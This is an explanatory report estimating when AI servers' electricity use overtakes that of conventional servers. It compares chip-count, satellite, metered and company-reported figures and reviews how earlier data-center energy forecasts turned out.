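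The 14 H100s that Vadari monitored for 18 days had an average utilization of 0.11%. Half had a program loaded and half did not, so they averaged about 110 watts each, or 16% of their rated power. If the world's AI servers drew the same share of their rated power as the university's, they would use more than two and a half times as much electricity as if they drew the same share as Vadari's cluster. Hyperscalers have records that could show which share is closer to normal, but they rarely publish them.

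## Estimates from chip production and from tracking construction sites

AI servers' electricity use can also be estimated without surveys of the server market, from the number of AI chips that manufacturers can produce or the size of the data centers that companies have built. Both methods usually give capacity in gigawatts, so converting the results to terawatt-hours requires assuming a load factor.

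### Counting chips through the packaging bottleneck

An accelerator needs its processor very close to its memory. TSMC, the Taiwanese company that manufactures most advanced chips, joins the two with a packaging method called CoWoS (chip-on-wafer-on-substrate). Nvidia, AMD and Google use it for their AI chips. In 2023 and 2024 these customers wanted more packaging than TSMC could supply, so TSMC's packaging capacity is a good guide to accelerator production in those years. The constraint continued in 2025, when the four largest chip designers took more than 90% of the world's CoWoS capacity and high-bandwidth memory, according to Epoch AI, a research organization that publishes data on AI.

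*Artificial intelligence* (Alex de Vries-Gao, 2025), a commentary in the journal Joule, uses this bottleneck to estimate AI's electricity use. Analysts put TSMC's capacity at about 126,500 wafers (round slices of silicon) in 2023 and 327,400 in 2024. One wafer is enough to package 29 chips of the H100's generation, but only 12 of AMD's larger MI300 chips. De Vries-Gao calculates from each company's share of the wafers that Nvidia could have produced about 5.2 million accelerators in the two years and AMD about 560,000.

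He then converts the number of chips into power in four steps. Nvidia and AMD used 57% of the packaging capacity, and the makers of most other chips do not publish the chips' size or power, so the last column assumes that the remaining capacity produced chips with the same power per wafer as Nvidia's and AMD's.

| Step | Nvidia and AMD (GW) | All chips packaged by TSMC (GW) |
|---|---|---|
| Rated power of the chips | 3.8 | 6.7 |
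| Rated power of whole servers (79% more) | 6.8 | 12.0 |
| Average draw, at 65% of rated power | 4.4 | 7.8 |
| With cooling and other overhead, at a PUE of 1.2 | 5.3 | 9.4 |

Over a full year, 5.3 to 9.4 GW comes to 46 to 82 TWh. This range covers only chips made in 2023 and 2024. TSMC planned to double its packaging capacity again in 2025, which de Vries-Gao estimated could bring the total to 23 GW by the end of that year. His university repeated the figure in December as the power that AI systems could require in 2025 (VU Amsterdam, 2025).

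The 23 GW estimate is compatible with AI servers still using less electricity than conventional ones in 2025. Over a full year, 23 GW comes to 201 TWh, more than the 193 TWh that Gartner gives for conventional servers in 2025, but that includes cooling. Without cooling, the annual figure is 168 TWh. The 23 GW is also the level at the end of the year, when many of the chips had only just left the factory.

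If TSMC's output was steady within each year and buyers took three months to install their chips, the AI servers running in 2025 would have drawn 10.8 GW on average, or 95 TWh over the year. That is exactly Gartner's figure for AI servers, but the exact match is luck, since an average draw of 55% to 75% of rated power, the range de Vries-Gao tests, gives 80 to 110 TWh.

### Epoch AI's 30 GW

Epoch AI, which starts from chip sales instead of packaging, estimates that running all the AI chips sold by the end of 2025 would take about 30 GW. It published this figure in January 2026 and has not published a newer worldwide total of the same kind. *What you need to know about AI energy use* (Ostrovsky, 2026), a July overview for Epoch AI, gives AI's power use only roughly, as "tens of gigawatts".

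The researchers estimate the number of Nvidia and AMD chips by dividing each company's revenue from AI chips by estimated prices. They estimate Google's chips from what Google pays its supplier, Broadcom, and rely more on company disclosures and analysts for Amazon and Huawei. They then multiply the number of chips by each chip's rated power, and multiply the result by 2.5 to cover the rest of the server, networking, cooling and other equipment.

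The 30 GW is therefore what the facilities would need if every chip ran at full power at once. Some reports present it as actual use. Business Today (2026), for example, wrote that AI data centers "were using" about 29.6 GW. At that rate they would use around 260 TWh a year, again far above Gartner's figure for conventional servers.

A fairer conversion starts from the combined rated power of the chips alone. In Epoch AI's quarterly data, this rises from 5.4 GW at the end of 2024 to 11.8 GW a year later. The second figure leaves out most of the last quarter's sales by Nvidia, Google and AMD. If those sales matched the previous quarter's, the total would be about 13 GW.

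Many of these chips were not yet running. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) puts the computing power sold by the end of 2025 at the equivalent of about 20 million H100s. If chips entered use three months after sale, about 16 million of these would have been in operation, and if they took six months, about 12 million. CoreWeave, which rents out AI chips, reported that installation took about three months in May 2025 and only weeks by the end of the year, but some chips also spend time with server manufacturers before they reach a data center.

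With a three-month delay, the chips running in 2025 had a combined rated power averaging 7.2 GW. Epoch AI multiplies chip power by 1.74 to include the rest of the computing equipment, which gives 12.5 GW, or 110 TWh over a year at full power. At 65% of rated power, as in de Vries-Gao's estimate, the chips and other equipment would have used 71 TWh. Servers alone would have used about 12% less, since the factor of 1.74 also covers storage and separate network equipment.

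### Why the two counts differ

Epoch AI's sales data show 5.1 million Nvidia accelerators for 2023 and 2024, within 2% of the number that de Vries-Gao derives from packaging. Nvidia's own disclosures also give Epoch AI's figures some support. Epoch AI's *Methodology* for chip sales compares its model's estimates of 4.3 million Hopper chips (the H100's generation) and 2.5 million newer Blackwell chips with the 4 million and 3 million that Nvidia said it had shipped by October 2025, excluding China. Correcting both estimates to match Nvidia's figures would add only about 0.4 GW to the 11.8 GW.

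De Vries-Gao also seems to have been roughly right about growth in 2025. He assumed that the power of newly produced chips would double, and Epoch AI's data imply that it grew by a factor of about 1.9 if the fourth quarter matched the third.

The main difference is in chips from other companies. For 2023 and 2024, de Vries-Gao's scaling adds 2.9 GW for them, while Epoch AI's data contain about 1.4 GW. The gap may arise because Google's and Amazon's chips use less power for the packaging they take up. Epoch AI's total is probably somewhat low, because its data omit Amazon before 2024 and assign no power to a million older Amazon chips sold that year. But its estimate is based on actual chip models, so the true figure is probably closer to it than to de Vries-Gao's.

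### Do the chip counts imply an earlier crossing?

The next table shows how the answer changes with average draw. The lowest share, 38%, comes from LBNL's assumptions for 2026, and 80% is the top of the range Epoch AI considers typical for large AI sites. All rows allow three months for installation and exclude cooling.

Neither source has a full count for 2026, so the table assumes that the rated power of AI servers in operation doubles that year and again in 2027. Ostrovsky reports that data centers' power requirements have been growing at about this rate. The table uses Gartner's figures for conventional servers.

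| Chip count | Average draw, share of rated power | 2025 (TWh) | 2026 (TWh) | When AI servers' rate of use takes the lead | First full year in the lead |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| de Vries-Gao | 38% | 56 | 121 | Start of April 2027 | 2027 |
| de Vries-Gao | 65% | 95 | 206 | Mid-June 2026 | 2026 |
| de Vries-Gao | 80% | 117 | 254 | Late February 2026 | 2026 |
| Epoch AI | 38% | 42 | 91 | Start of September 2027 | 2028 |
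| Epoch AI | 65% | 71 | 156 | Mid-November 2026 | 2027 |
| Epoch AI | 80% | 88 | 192 | Late July 2026 | 2027 |
| Gartner | – | 95 | 175 | Early October 2026 | 2027 |

De Vries-Gao's own assumptions imply an earlier crossing, by almost four months, and make 2026 the first full year in which AI servers use more electricity than conventional servers. But this result depends on his 65% figure, which he multiplies directly by rated power. The figure comes from a press report on how long GPUs last, which gives 60% to 70% as the typical *utilization* of AI chips. In LBNL's formula, a server at 65% utilization draws only 52.5% of its rated power on average.

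At 52.5%, the chips in his count would use 77 TWh in 2025 and 167 TWh in 2026. AI servers would then overtake conventional servers in electricity use in early October 2026, as in Gartner's forecast. His count may also be too high for chips from companies other than Nvidia and AMD, which would make the date later. Doubling his total in 2026 would require about 25 GW of new servers, the most that the memory supply allows, by the IEA's estimate.

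The estimates in the rows at 38%, by contrast, are probably too low, because they combine LBNL's average draw with Epoch AI's chip count. They put AI servers' use at 42 TWh worldwide in 2025, but Smith and colleagues' figures imply at least 62 TWh that year for American AI servers alone. Smith and colleagues pair their low average draw with a much larger chip count. The IDC data they use show about 5.1 million GPUs shipped in 2024, while Epoch AI counts 4.3 million from Nvidia and AMD worldwide. Epoch AI leaves out lesser models such as Nvidia's L40, which Gartner may include.

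Rental prices provide some evidence that AI chips are busy. Epoch AI reports that the hourly price of renting a GPU rose about 30% in the first months of 2026, which suggests that few were unused for lack of customers. But customers can leave rented chips idle, and a busy chip does not always draw much power.

Gartner's figure of 95 TWh for 2025 is at the high end of what the chip counts support. If Epoch AI's chip count is right and installation takes three months, the servers would have had to average 87% of their rated power to use that much electricity, more than researchers measured even for most demanding training jobs. Gartner probably counts more machines or allows less time for installation. Its figure of 175 TWh for 2026 is easier to reconcile with both counts, as long as AI servers draw well over half of their rated power.

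### Measuring data centers from above

Satellite images can help check whether there are data centers to house the chips. According to Epoch AI's *Methodology* for data centers, its researchers find sites through news reports, permits and company announcements, then buy detailed images of them. Large cooling units, rows of backup generators and an electrical substation distinguish a modern AI data center from a warehouse. Earlier images show when builders cleared the land and finished each roof.

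The cooling equipment also shows roughly how much power the computers inside can use, because almost all of that electricity turns into heat. The researchers estimate the capacity of each unit from its type, its size and the number of its fans, and then calculate:

Computing power = capacity per cooling unit × number of units ÷ cooling overhead

Total facility power = computing power × peak PUE

The cooling overhead allows for heat from other equipment, such as power supplies. Epoch AI usually sets peak PUE, the ratio of the two capacities, at 1.2 for hyperscalers and 1.4 for other companies.

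At a Google building in Omaha, Nebraska, the researchers counted seven cooling towers with two fans each and estimated a cooling capacity of 210.5 megawatts (MW). The water flow stated in a permit gives almost exactly the same figure. But the method first gave an implausible 1.5 GW for a single building at a Microsoft site in Wisconsin, because the researchers had mistaken one kind of cooling unit for another.

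Permits for backup generators, statements by companies and known numbers of chips provide further checks. For each building at OpenAI's Stargate site in Abilene, Texas, figures from six sources ranged from 139 to 190 MW, and the researchers settled on 147 MW. They expect about 80% of their estimates of computing power to be within a factor of 1.4 of the true value.

In late November 2026, Epoch AI covered 96 sites with a combined 15.1 GW of computing power, or 19.6 GW with cooling and other overhead. The largest, an Amazon site in New Carlisle, Indiana, that Anthropic uses, had 1,037 MW of computing power. Epoch AI estimates that such sites use 60% to 80% of their capacity on average. At that rate, the computing equipment at the 96 sites would use 79 to 106 TWh a year, about half of what Gartner's figures imply for all AI servers at that time.

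The sites hold an estimated 46% of the world's AI computing power. If they also have 46% of the electrical capacity for AI computing, the world total is about 33 GW, which would use 173 to 230 TWh a year. Gartner's annual totals imply a rate of about 210 TWh a year in late November, which is within that range. The agreement is weaker evidence than it looks, because Epoch AI calculates the 46% from its own chip sales data. Epoch AI also gives a range of 30% to 79% for the sites' share, which would put the world total anywhere from 19 to 50 GW.

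### Tripled capacity and slower growth in electricity use

The IEA does its own satellite tracking. In April 2026 it reported that the capacity of "AI factories", its term for the most advanced data centers designed specifically for AI, had more than tripled in the previous 18 months. Tripling in 18 months means growing by a factor of 2.1 each year, close to the doubling assumed in the table of chip counts.

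Yet the IEA also estimates that electricity use by AI-focused data centers grew only 50% in 2025. The two periods overlap only partly, and the broader category presumably includes older AI sites that grew more slowly. Another likely reason for the gap is that some buildings are only partly filled. Operators install servers in stages, and the IEA notes that they often start with a larger grid connection than they need. Satellite images can show a finished roof and a full set of cooling units months before all the servers are installed.

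Satellite tracking shows which projects are being built more reliably than announcements do. OpenAI and its partners plan more than 9 GW for Stargate by 2029, but Epoch AI's *AI energy use* puts the amount in operation in April 2026 at 0.3 GW. Epoch AI's *Largest AI data centers ranked by power capacity, 2026* (2026) reports that the Abilene site alone had reached 824 MW of computing power by November. The IEA used satellite images to check American plans for gas-fired power at data centers and found that developers had begun clearing land or building at only about a fifth of the projects.

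Epoch AI includes a planned site only if construction has started and completion seems likely, but the construction schedules of these sites still change. Microsoft paused the second phase of its Wisconsin site in January 2025. Epoch AI now expects that site to have 2,263 MW when it is finished in 2028, which would make it the largest site it tracks at that time.

Other sites are hard to detect. Many of Amazon's standard buildings have no obvious cooling equipment outside, although a single building can hold tens of thousands of AI chips. Data centers below 100 MW get less news coverage and are easier to miss, but together they could use a lot of electricity. Chip counts include the hardware at these sites, but they also include chips still in storage, which site tracking leaves out. Because the two methods have different errors, an estimate from each is more useful than two from the same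 method.

### What the 64.4 GW of American grid power includes

S&P Global's 451 Research unit estimates 64.4 GW of grid power for American data centers at the end of 2025, but the figure covers much more than AI. It includes cryptocurrency mines, hyperscalers' sites and sites rented to other companies, and it counts power for cooling and lighting as well as computers.

If those sites drew 64.4 GW all year, they would use 564 TWh, more than Gartner's 447 TWh for the whole world in 2025. The figure must therefore be closer to peak demand or contracted capacity than to average use. It grew 25% during 2025, so it averaged about 58 GW over the year. Smith and colleagues' estimate of 234 TWh for American data centers would imply a load factor of 46%, close to the one-half that they assume and that Gartner's figures imply.

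However, the two estimates do not cover the same sites. 451 Research does not list small sites among its categories, and removing a quarter of the 234 TWh to account for them would lower the load factor to about 35%. Removing cryptocurrency mines from the 58 GW would raise it, but S&P Global doesn't report how much of the power goes to mining.

The 64.4 GW figure does not separate AI servers from conventional ones, so it cannot show when AI servers overtake them. It also excludes electricity that data centers generate themselves, so it will leave out more of AI's growth if developers build the gas-fired plants they have planned.

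## What electricity meters and company reports show

Electricity meters record how much a customer used, so nobody has to assume a load factor. Ireland publishes meter readings for its data centers, and some of the largest technology companies report their yearly electricity use. These figures cover only part of the world total, but readers can use them to test whether Gartner's growth rates are plausible.

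### Ireland's meters

Ireland's Central Statistics Office reported in July 2026 that the country's data centers used 7,663 gigawatt-hours (7.7 TWh) in 2025, 10% more than in 2024. They used 23% of all metered electricity, up from 5% in 2015. Other customers' use rose by 2%, so data centers accounted for almost two-thirds of the national increase.

Even this series involves some judgment, because the meter records do not label data centers. The statisticians identify them by searching for the names of known operators, reading industry reports and looking into customers with very high use. They probably miss server rooms in ordinary offices, because those share a meter with the rest of the building.

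Irish data centers' electricity use grew by more than 30% in both 2021 and 2022, by 20% in 2023, and by 10% in both 2024 and 2025. Growth didn't pick up during 2025, and use in the last quarter was 9% higher than a year earlier.

Growth in Ireland is therefore slower than the 15.5% that Gartner estimates for the world in 2025, and shows no sign of accelerating. But Ireland accounts for less than 2% of Gartner's total, and AI companies have built mostly in the United States.

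### American electricity sales

American utilities report their electricity sales to commercial customers, which include most data centers. CleanTechnica's *Commercial Electricity Sales Have Soared in Virginia, Driven by Data Centers* (2026), a reprint of an EIA article, reports that these sales rose by nearly 30 TWh in Virginia between 2019 and 2025. Only Texas, a much larger state, had comparable growth. Virginia's increase is almost six times the increase in electricity use by Ireland's data centers over the same years.

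The EIA attributes most of Virginia's growth to data centers, but electric vehicles and the electrification of buildings also contributed. The sales figures don't show how much each added. Texas has a larger population and economy, so other customers probably account for more of the increase there.

National figures have the same problem. According to the IEA's *Electricity demand grew more than twice as fast as overall energy demand*, American demand rose 2% in 2025, and data centers contributed around half of the increase. Smith and colleagues' figures imply that the country used about 4,100 TWh in 2024, so data centers would have added roughly 40 TWh, close to the 42 TWh that Smith and colleagues estimate. But the two figures are not independent, because the IEA's model builds on LBNL's.

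The IEA's estimate is evidence against the press figure of 204 TWh for American data centers in 2026. If those data centers reached 204 TWh by growing at Gartner's worldwide rates, they would have added only about 22 TWh in 2025, or a quarter of the national increase.

For 2026, however, the IEA's *Electricity Mid-Year Update 2026* (2026) forecasts that American electricity demand will grow by close to 2% again, or about 80 TWh, led by data centers, air conditioning and industry. Smith and colleagues expect data centers alone to add 68 TWh, which would leave only about 12 TWh for growth in all other uses. The 43 TWh implied by the press figure fits the forecast more easily.

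World demand is even less useful as a test. The IEA's *Global electricity demand growth set to accelerate* (2026) forecasts growth of 3.6% in 2026, or about 1,030 TWh, up from 3% in 2025, when the world used 28,600 TWh. Gartner expects data centers to add 118 TWh in 2026, compared with 60 TWh in 2025. The extra 58 TWh is 0.2% of world demand, and the IEA warns that a strong El Niño could raise the need for cooling. A hot summer could easily hide the acceleration that Gartner forecasts, or produce a similar rise without it.

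### What Google and Microsoft report

Google's data centers used 30.8 TWh in 2024, according to TechRadar's *Google's data centers using more power than ever before*. New Project Media's *Google's global electricity consumption grew to 43.6 TWh last year* (2026) reports that they used 11.8 TWh more in 2025, which brings the total to 42.6 TWh. S&P Global's *Google's search for power sustainability is yielding results, but AI slows progress* (2026) puts the growth at 38.4%. In its headline, New Project Media applies this rate to the whole company, whose use grew slightly more slowly.

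Growth in Google's electricity use is speeding up. Its data centers' use grew by an average of 21% a year between 2020 and 2024. Axios' *Google's AI boom sends emissions, power use soaring* (2026) reports that the whole company's use grew by 27% in 2024 and 37% in 2025.

Microsoft's electricity use is growing slightly more slowly in percentage terms. Its *Environmental Data Fact Sheet 2026* reports 37.0 TWh for the year to June 2025, up 24% from 29.8 TWh. Growth was 27% the previous year and 30% the year before that. The increase in TWh has still been larger each year. In North America, the growth rate rose from 20% to 26%.

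| | Earlier year (TWh) | Latest year (TWh) | Growth |
|---|---|---|---|
| Google, data centers, calendar 2024 and 2025 | 30.8 | 42.6 | 38% |
| Microsoft, whole company, years to June 2024 and June 2025 | 29.8 | 37.0 | 24% |

Microsoft's figure includes offices and leased data centers. The data centers it owns used 15.9 TWh, or 43% of the total, and most of the rest probably went to leased ones. At Google, everything other than data centers uses only about 1 TWh.

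Microsoft also lists how much electricity its own data centers use by location. Those in Dublin used 1.3 TWh, about 18% of what the CSO recorded for all Irish data centers in the same four quarters. Boydton, Virginia, used the most of any listed location, at 3.1 TWh. The list doesn't include Microsoft's unfinished site in Wisconsin. If that site ran at 80% of the capacity Epoch AI expects it to have in 2028, it would use as much electricity as all the listed locations combined.

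Company reports include estimates as well as meter readings. Where Microsoft has no direct data, it estimates electricity use from a site's capacity in megawatts. The accounting firm Deloitte reviewed Microsoft's company-wide total for the latest year, but not the list of locations. Microsoft counts only facilities that it controls, so its total probably leaves out electricity used for AI computing that it rents as a service from companies such as CoreWeave.

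### Estimating Amazon's use

The climate chapter and data tables in Amazon's sustainability report for 2025 give emissions but no electricity total. Amazon reports that emissions from purchased electricity rose 34%, partly because of data centers and partly because of electric delivery vans and the electrification of buildings. The trade publication Trellis notes that Amazon does not give separate emissions for its cloud business.

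Emissions are a poor measure of electricity use because companies subtract the clean electricity they have contracted for. Microsoft's emissions from purchased electricity, counted this way, rose more than tenfold in the year to June 2025, largely because it stopped using certain short-term renewable energy certificates. Google's fell 3% in 2025, while its data centers used 38% more electricity.

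Water provides a better clue. Quartz (2026) reports that Amazon's data centers withdrew about 2.5 billion gallons in 2025 and used 0.12 liters for each kilowatt-hour of electricity. Dividing the first figure by the second gives about 79 TWh:

9.46 billion liters ÷ 0.12 liters per kilowatt-hour = 79 billion kilowatt-hours

The estimate is valid only if both numbers cover the same sites. Companies often calculate this ratio using only the computing equipment's electricity. If Amazon does so, multiplying by its power usage effectiveness (PUE) of 1.14 would raise the total to about 90 TWh.

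The same figures imply a rough growth rate for electricity use. Amazon says that water use fell 2% at the facilities it owns and operates, while the ratio of water use to electricity use fell from 0.15 to 0.12. If the ratio covers the same facilities, their electricity use grew by about 22%, though rounding alone allows anything from 14% to 32%. Amazon's cloud revenue grew 20% in 2025, close to the middle of that range.

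### Testing Gartner's growth rates

Google and Microsoft together reported using 79.6 TWh, or 18% of Gartner's figure of 447 TWh for 2025. Adding 79 TWh for Amazon raises the share to about 35%, and adding Meta would raise it further. The periods don't match exactly because Microsoft's reporting year ended in June. If Microsoft's use kept growing at the same pace, it used about 41 TWh in calendar 2025, which would raise its combined share with Google to 19%.

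Electricity use by Google and Microsoft grew 31%, twice the 15.5% growth in Gartner's world total for 2025. For Gartner's figure to be right, use by everyone else must have grown by about 13%, or by 10% if the estimates for Amazon are right. These rates are close to Ireland's 10%, and Gartner's 15.5% is close to the IEA's estimate of 17%, so Gartner's figure looks reasonable.

Growth of 26% in 2026 is harder to reconcile with the company figures. The table shows how fast electricity use at all other data centers would have to grow for the world total to reach Gartner's 565 TWh.

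| Companies counted | Their growth in the latest year | Growth elsewhere, 2025 | Needed elsewhere in 2026 if the companies repeat that growth | Needed elsewhere in 2026 if the companies grow 50% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Google and Microsoft | 31% | 13% | 25% | 21% |
| Google, Microsoft and Amazon | 27% | 10% | 26% | 13% |

If the three companies grow no faster than before, growth everywhere else has to more than double to reach Gartner's total. The total is easier to reach if the three companies speed up, but average growth of 50% would be well above even Google's rate in 2025. Some of the acceleration could come from Meta, companies that rent out AI chips, and Chinese operators, none of which are in the table.

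New data center capacity is some evidence for faster growth in electricity use. Amazon says it added more than 1.2 GW in the last quarter of 2025. Running at half capacity on average, those data centers would use about 5 TWh in a full year, nearly all of it after 2025.

The metered and company figures above all end before 2026, so they cannot yet confirm the acceleration. If Google and the CSO follow this year's publication schedule, they will publish their 2026 figures around the middle of 2027. Microsoft's next report will cover only the first half of 2026. The EIA's monthly sales data appear sooner, but they combine data centers with other commercial customers.

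### Official data collection

In March, the US Energy Information Administration (EIA, 2026) launched three pilot surveys to help fill the gap in US data. One covers Texas, one Washington state, and one Northern Virginia and Washington, DC. The EIA identified 196 companies and planned to ask each about at least one data center. The questions cover electricity consumption, energy sources, the site and its servers.

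Companies may decline to answer the EIA's pilot surveys, according to the agency's letter to Senator Elizabeth Warren. A company with dozens of sites can also take part by reporting on just one, so the EIA can use the pilots to test its questions but not to calculate a national total. Senator Warren's office (2026) says the EIA plans to finish the pilots by 30 September 2026 and then run a mandatory survey. The agency must first publish its proposal and invite comments, so mandatory figures are unlikely before 2027.

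The EIA is moving slowly because two cryptocurrency mining companies sued over an earlier attempt. In 2024 the agency used emergency powers to begin a survey of cryptocurrency mines, but stopped after the companies sued. Kearney reports for Reuters that the agency's head expects to assemble a "patchwork quilt" of information before launching a regular survey.

The European Union's 2023 Energy Efficiency Directive already requires operators of data centers with at least 500 kilowatts of computing equipment to report their energy use to a European database. The threshold excludes the small server rooms that LBNL counts, so even full compliance would not give a total comparable with LBNL's.

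### Why the crossing is hard to observe

A utility's meter records all the electricity entering a site, whether it powers AI servers, conventional servers, storage or cooling. Neither the CSO's figures nor Microsoft's tables separate AI from other computing. S&P Global attributes the growth in Google's electricity use largely to AI, but gives no figure for AI's share.

Growth in a company's total electricity use can suggest how much AI uses, but the estimate depends on how much the electricity use of conventional computing changed. Google's data centers used more than twice as much electricity in 2025 as in 2022. Suppose they used 21 TWh in 2022, all for conventional computing. If conventional use then stayed flat, as it nearly does in Gartner's worldwide figures for conventional servers, AI used 21.6 TWh in 2025, just over half the total. If conventional use instead grew 9% a year, the rate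 the IEA projected for conventional servers, AI used only 15.4 TWh, or 36%.

Operators could measure how much electricity their AI servers and conventional servers each use. Meta, for example, already takes power readings from individual racks. A worldwide total would require many operators to publish such readings and to agree on which machines are AI servers and how to count servers that do both kinds of work.

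A mandatory American survey could collect this information, but it may come too late to record when AI servers began using more electricity than conventional ones. Smith and colleagues' figures suggest that this happened in the United States in 2025. A survey that starts in 2027 could show that AI servers use more, but it could date the change only if operators had kept separate records for earlier years.

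## How earlier forecasts of data center electricity turned out

Nobody can yet check Gartner's figures for 2026 and 2027 against metered use, but older forecasts show how large errors in this field can be. Gartner alone has published three sets of figures since 2024.

### Gartner's 2024 figure for AI servers

In November 2024, Gartner (2024) forecast 500 TWh for "incremental AI-optimized servers" in 2027. The June 2026 forecast for that year is 258 TWh, almost 50% lower, but the two figures measure different things.

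The 500 TWh figure came from research on AI chips that Cao, Priestley and colleagues (2024) published in *Emerging Tech* for Gartner's clients that August. They described it as the electricity for "infrastructure to run the incremental AI servers", so it probably includes cooling. The 258 TWh figure comes from separate research and covers only the servers.

A bigger problem is that the word "incremental" is ambiguous. The 500 TWh probably covers every AI server added since some starting year, which would make it close to a total for AI. Intelligent Data Centres' *Gartner predicts power shortages will restrict 40% of AI data centres* (2024) reproduces a chart caption about power for "newly added AI servers per year", which taken literally would limit the 500 TWh to servers installed in 2027. ITPro's *Power supply shortages are a ticking time bomb for data center operators* gives values from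 the same series of 195 TWh in 2023, 335 in 2025 and 401 in 2026. Most servers from those years would still be running in 2027, so if the caption were literally true, AI would use over 1,400 TWh that year, twice what Gartner now expects for all data centers.

The table compares that series with the June 2026 forecast. The third row adds a share of the electricity used for cooling and other infrastructure, in proportion to server use.

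| | 2025 (TWh) | 2026 (TWh) | 2027 (TWh) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2024 series, "incremental" AI servers | 335 | 401 | 500 |
| June 2026, AI servers only | 95 | 175 | 258 |
| June 2026, AI servers with infrastructure | 147 | 267 | 395 |
| 2024 series ÷ June 2026 with infrastructure | 2.3 | 1.5 | 1.3 |

Including infrastructure reduces the cut for 2027 from a half to about a fifth. But the older figure for 2025 is still more than twice the newer one, and no fixed allowance for cooling or anything else would make the two series match. Counting whole AI data centers doesn't explain the difference either, since the IEA's figures imply that they used only about 139 TWh in 2025. The 195 TWh figure for 2023 is even harder to believe, because De Vries-Gao's count gives at most 82 TWh a year, including cooling, for all the AI chips that TSMC packaged in 2023 and 2024 combined.

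Gartner's 2024 series was probably far too high for the years closest to publication, where errors should be smallest, although Gartner did not simply halve a forecast. In the same release, Gartner mentions growth of up to 160% "over the next two years". This is probably the 2.6-fold rise to 500 TWh, which takes four years in Gartner's own figures, from 2023 to 2027.

CBINEWS's *数据中心扩张到2030年将撞上电力高墙，电网供应或无法跟上需求* (2026), an article in the Chinese trade press, points out that 565 TWh in 2026 is more than the 500 TWh Gartner had earlier forecast for AI servers in 2027. The 565 TWh covers all data centers, so the comparison does not show that AI is ahead of the forecast. Gartner's current figure for AI servers in 2026, even with infrastructure included, is a third below the 401 TWh in the older series.

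### From 980 to over 1,200 TWh in seven months

Gartner's November 2025 forecast is a better comparison because it starts from almost the same 2025 figures as the June 2026 forecast. In November, Gartner expected all data centers to use 980 TWh in 2030. In June, it expected them to use over 1,200 TWh, at least 22% more. The expected increase from 2025 to 2030 rose by at least 42%, from 532 TWh to at least 753 TWh.

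Gartner's November release has no figures for 2026 or 2027, so the table uses estimates that assume constant percentage growth from 2025 to 2030. The June figure for AI servers in 2030 is the rough estimate of 570 TWh that follows from Gartner's growth rates for 2027.

| | November 2025 (TWh) | June 2026 (TWh) | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| All data centers, 2025 | 448 | 447 | 0% |
| All data centers, 2026 | 524 | 565 | +8% |
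| All data centers, 2027 | 613 | 702 | +15% |
| All data centers, 2030 | 980 | over 1,200 | at least +22% |
| AI servers, 2025 | 93 | 95 | +2% |
| AI servers, 2026 | 126 | 175 | +38% |
| AI servers, 2027 | 172 | 258 | +50% |
| AI servers, 2030 | 432 | about 570 | about +32% |

The changes for AI servers in 2026 and 2027 are probably somewhat overstated, because Gartner may already have expected faster growth in the early years. Even so, the forecast for AI servers changed much more than the forecast for the total. Gartner does not explain the revisions in its June release.

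The 204 TWh that the press reported for American data centers in 2026 very likely comes from Gartner. Gartner's November release put data centers at 4% of American electricity use in 2025, or roughly 167 TWh, and growth at Gartner's worldwide rate would bring that to about 211 TWh in 2026. Gartner's American estimate for 2025 is well below LBNL's 234 TWh.

In both 2024 and 2025, Gartner published its forecast within about a week of its November conference in London. This year it does not appear to have published one around either the London conference or the Tokyo conference, which ended on 3 December. The last conference in the series starts in Las Vegas on 8 December. For now, the June figures remain current.

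### The runaway growth that did not come

The industry was also worried about running out of electricity twenty years ago. In slides for a Gartner conference, IBM (2007) cited energy researcher Jonathan Koomey's estimate that data centers' energy use had doubled in five years. IBM also expected server installations to grow sixfold between 2000 and 2010. In March 2008 the Uptime Institute, which studies data centers, surveyed 311 managers of company sites, and 42% expected to run out of power capacity within one to two years unless they expanded, according to eWeek's *Data Centers Nearing Power-Usage, Cost Crisis* (2008).

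Gartner's 2024 prediction that power shortages would constrain 40% of AI data centers by 2027 resembles one it made in 2006. It predicted then that by the end of 2008, half of the world's data centers would lack the power and cooling for the newest high-density equipment (IT Jungle, 2006). Morgan (2007), in *Gartner Warns IT Is Running Out of Space and Juice*, described the firm repeating the warning a year later. Around 2010, according to the trade magazine Mission Critical, a Gartner analyst expected the problems to become significantly worse once the server market recovered from the recession.

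Those predictions were about individual sites. A company can run out of power in one building while the world's total hardly changes, so later data on worldwide use don't prove the predictions wrong. The projections of runaway worldwide growth did fail. By Morgan's account, data centers used only about half the expected share of the world's electricity.

*Recalibrating global data center energy-use estimates* (Masanet, Shehabi and colleagues, 2020) is the best-known account of what happened instead. Koomey, a co-author, lists the main results in a blog post, *Our article on changes in data center electricity use* (2020). Data centers worldwide used 194 TWh in 2010 and 205 TWh in 2018, an increase of 6%. The researchers measured computing output by the number of compute instances, each of which is roughly one virtual computer running on a physical server. By 2018, that number had risen to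 6.5 times its 2010 level.

If each instance had needed as much electricity in 2018 as in 2010, data centers would have used about 1,260 TWh, slightly more than Gartner now forecasts for 2030. Models that scale up an older estimate, which AGCI's *March 2020 Research Review* (2020) calls extrapolation-based, can overestimate electricity use in this way. Masanet and colleagues instead worked from the equipment installed and the electricity each type used, as LBNL does.

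Their result is still an estimate, as nobody has an exact record of past use. *How much energy do data centers use?*, a blog post by a co-author of the 2022 review of 258 estimates, gives two figures for 2020 from the research groups that the review found credible. Masanet's is 196 TWh, and that of Ralph Hintemann, a researcher at Borderstep, is 400 TWh. The IEA's figure for 2024 is 415 TWh, so use grew by about 21% a year after 2020 if Masanet's number is right, but hardly at all if Hintemann's is. Such slow growth is hard to reconcile with the increases in data from Google, Microsoft and Irish electricity meters.

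### Which of those savings remain for AI

The number of physical servers grew by only 30% between 2010 and 2018, because owners used virtualization to put about five times as much work on each one. PUE fell by 25%. Together, these numbers imply that computing equipment used only about 9% more electricity per server. Storage also became more efficient, with drives using just over a tenth as much energy per terabyte as before.

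Virtualization could save so much because the old servers were mostly idle. A Gartner analyst quoted by Mission Critical put the average utilization of ordinary servers at 12%. AI training servers have much less idle capacity, since LBNL assumes they already run at 80%. Inference servers have more, since LBNL assumes they run at 20%. By LBNL's formula, raising an H100 server from 20% to 80% utilization doubles its average power and quadruples its work, so it uses half as much electricity per unit of work. A company would then have to run fewer servers to save electricity overall, and users might wait longer for replies at busy times.

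Cooling offers much smaller savings. LBNL puts PUE at 1.145 for American facilities with AI equipment, so eliminating all their overhead would save less than 13%. Another 25% reduction is impossible because it would take PUE below 1. Older sites with conventional servers still have room to improve, but most of the growth is elsewhere. Better storage would also save little, because storage uses only around 5% of data center electricity.

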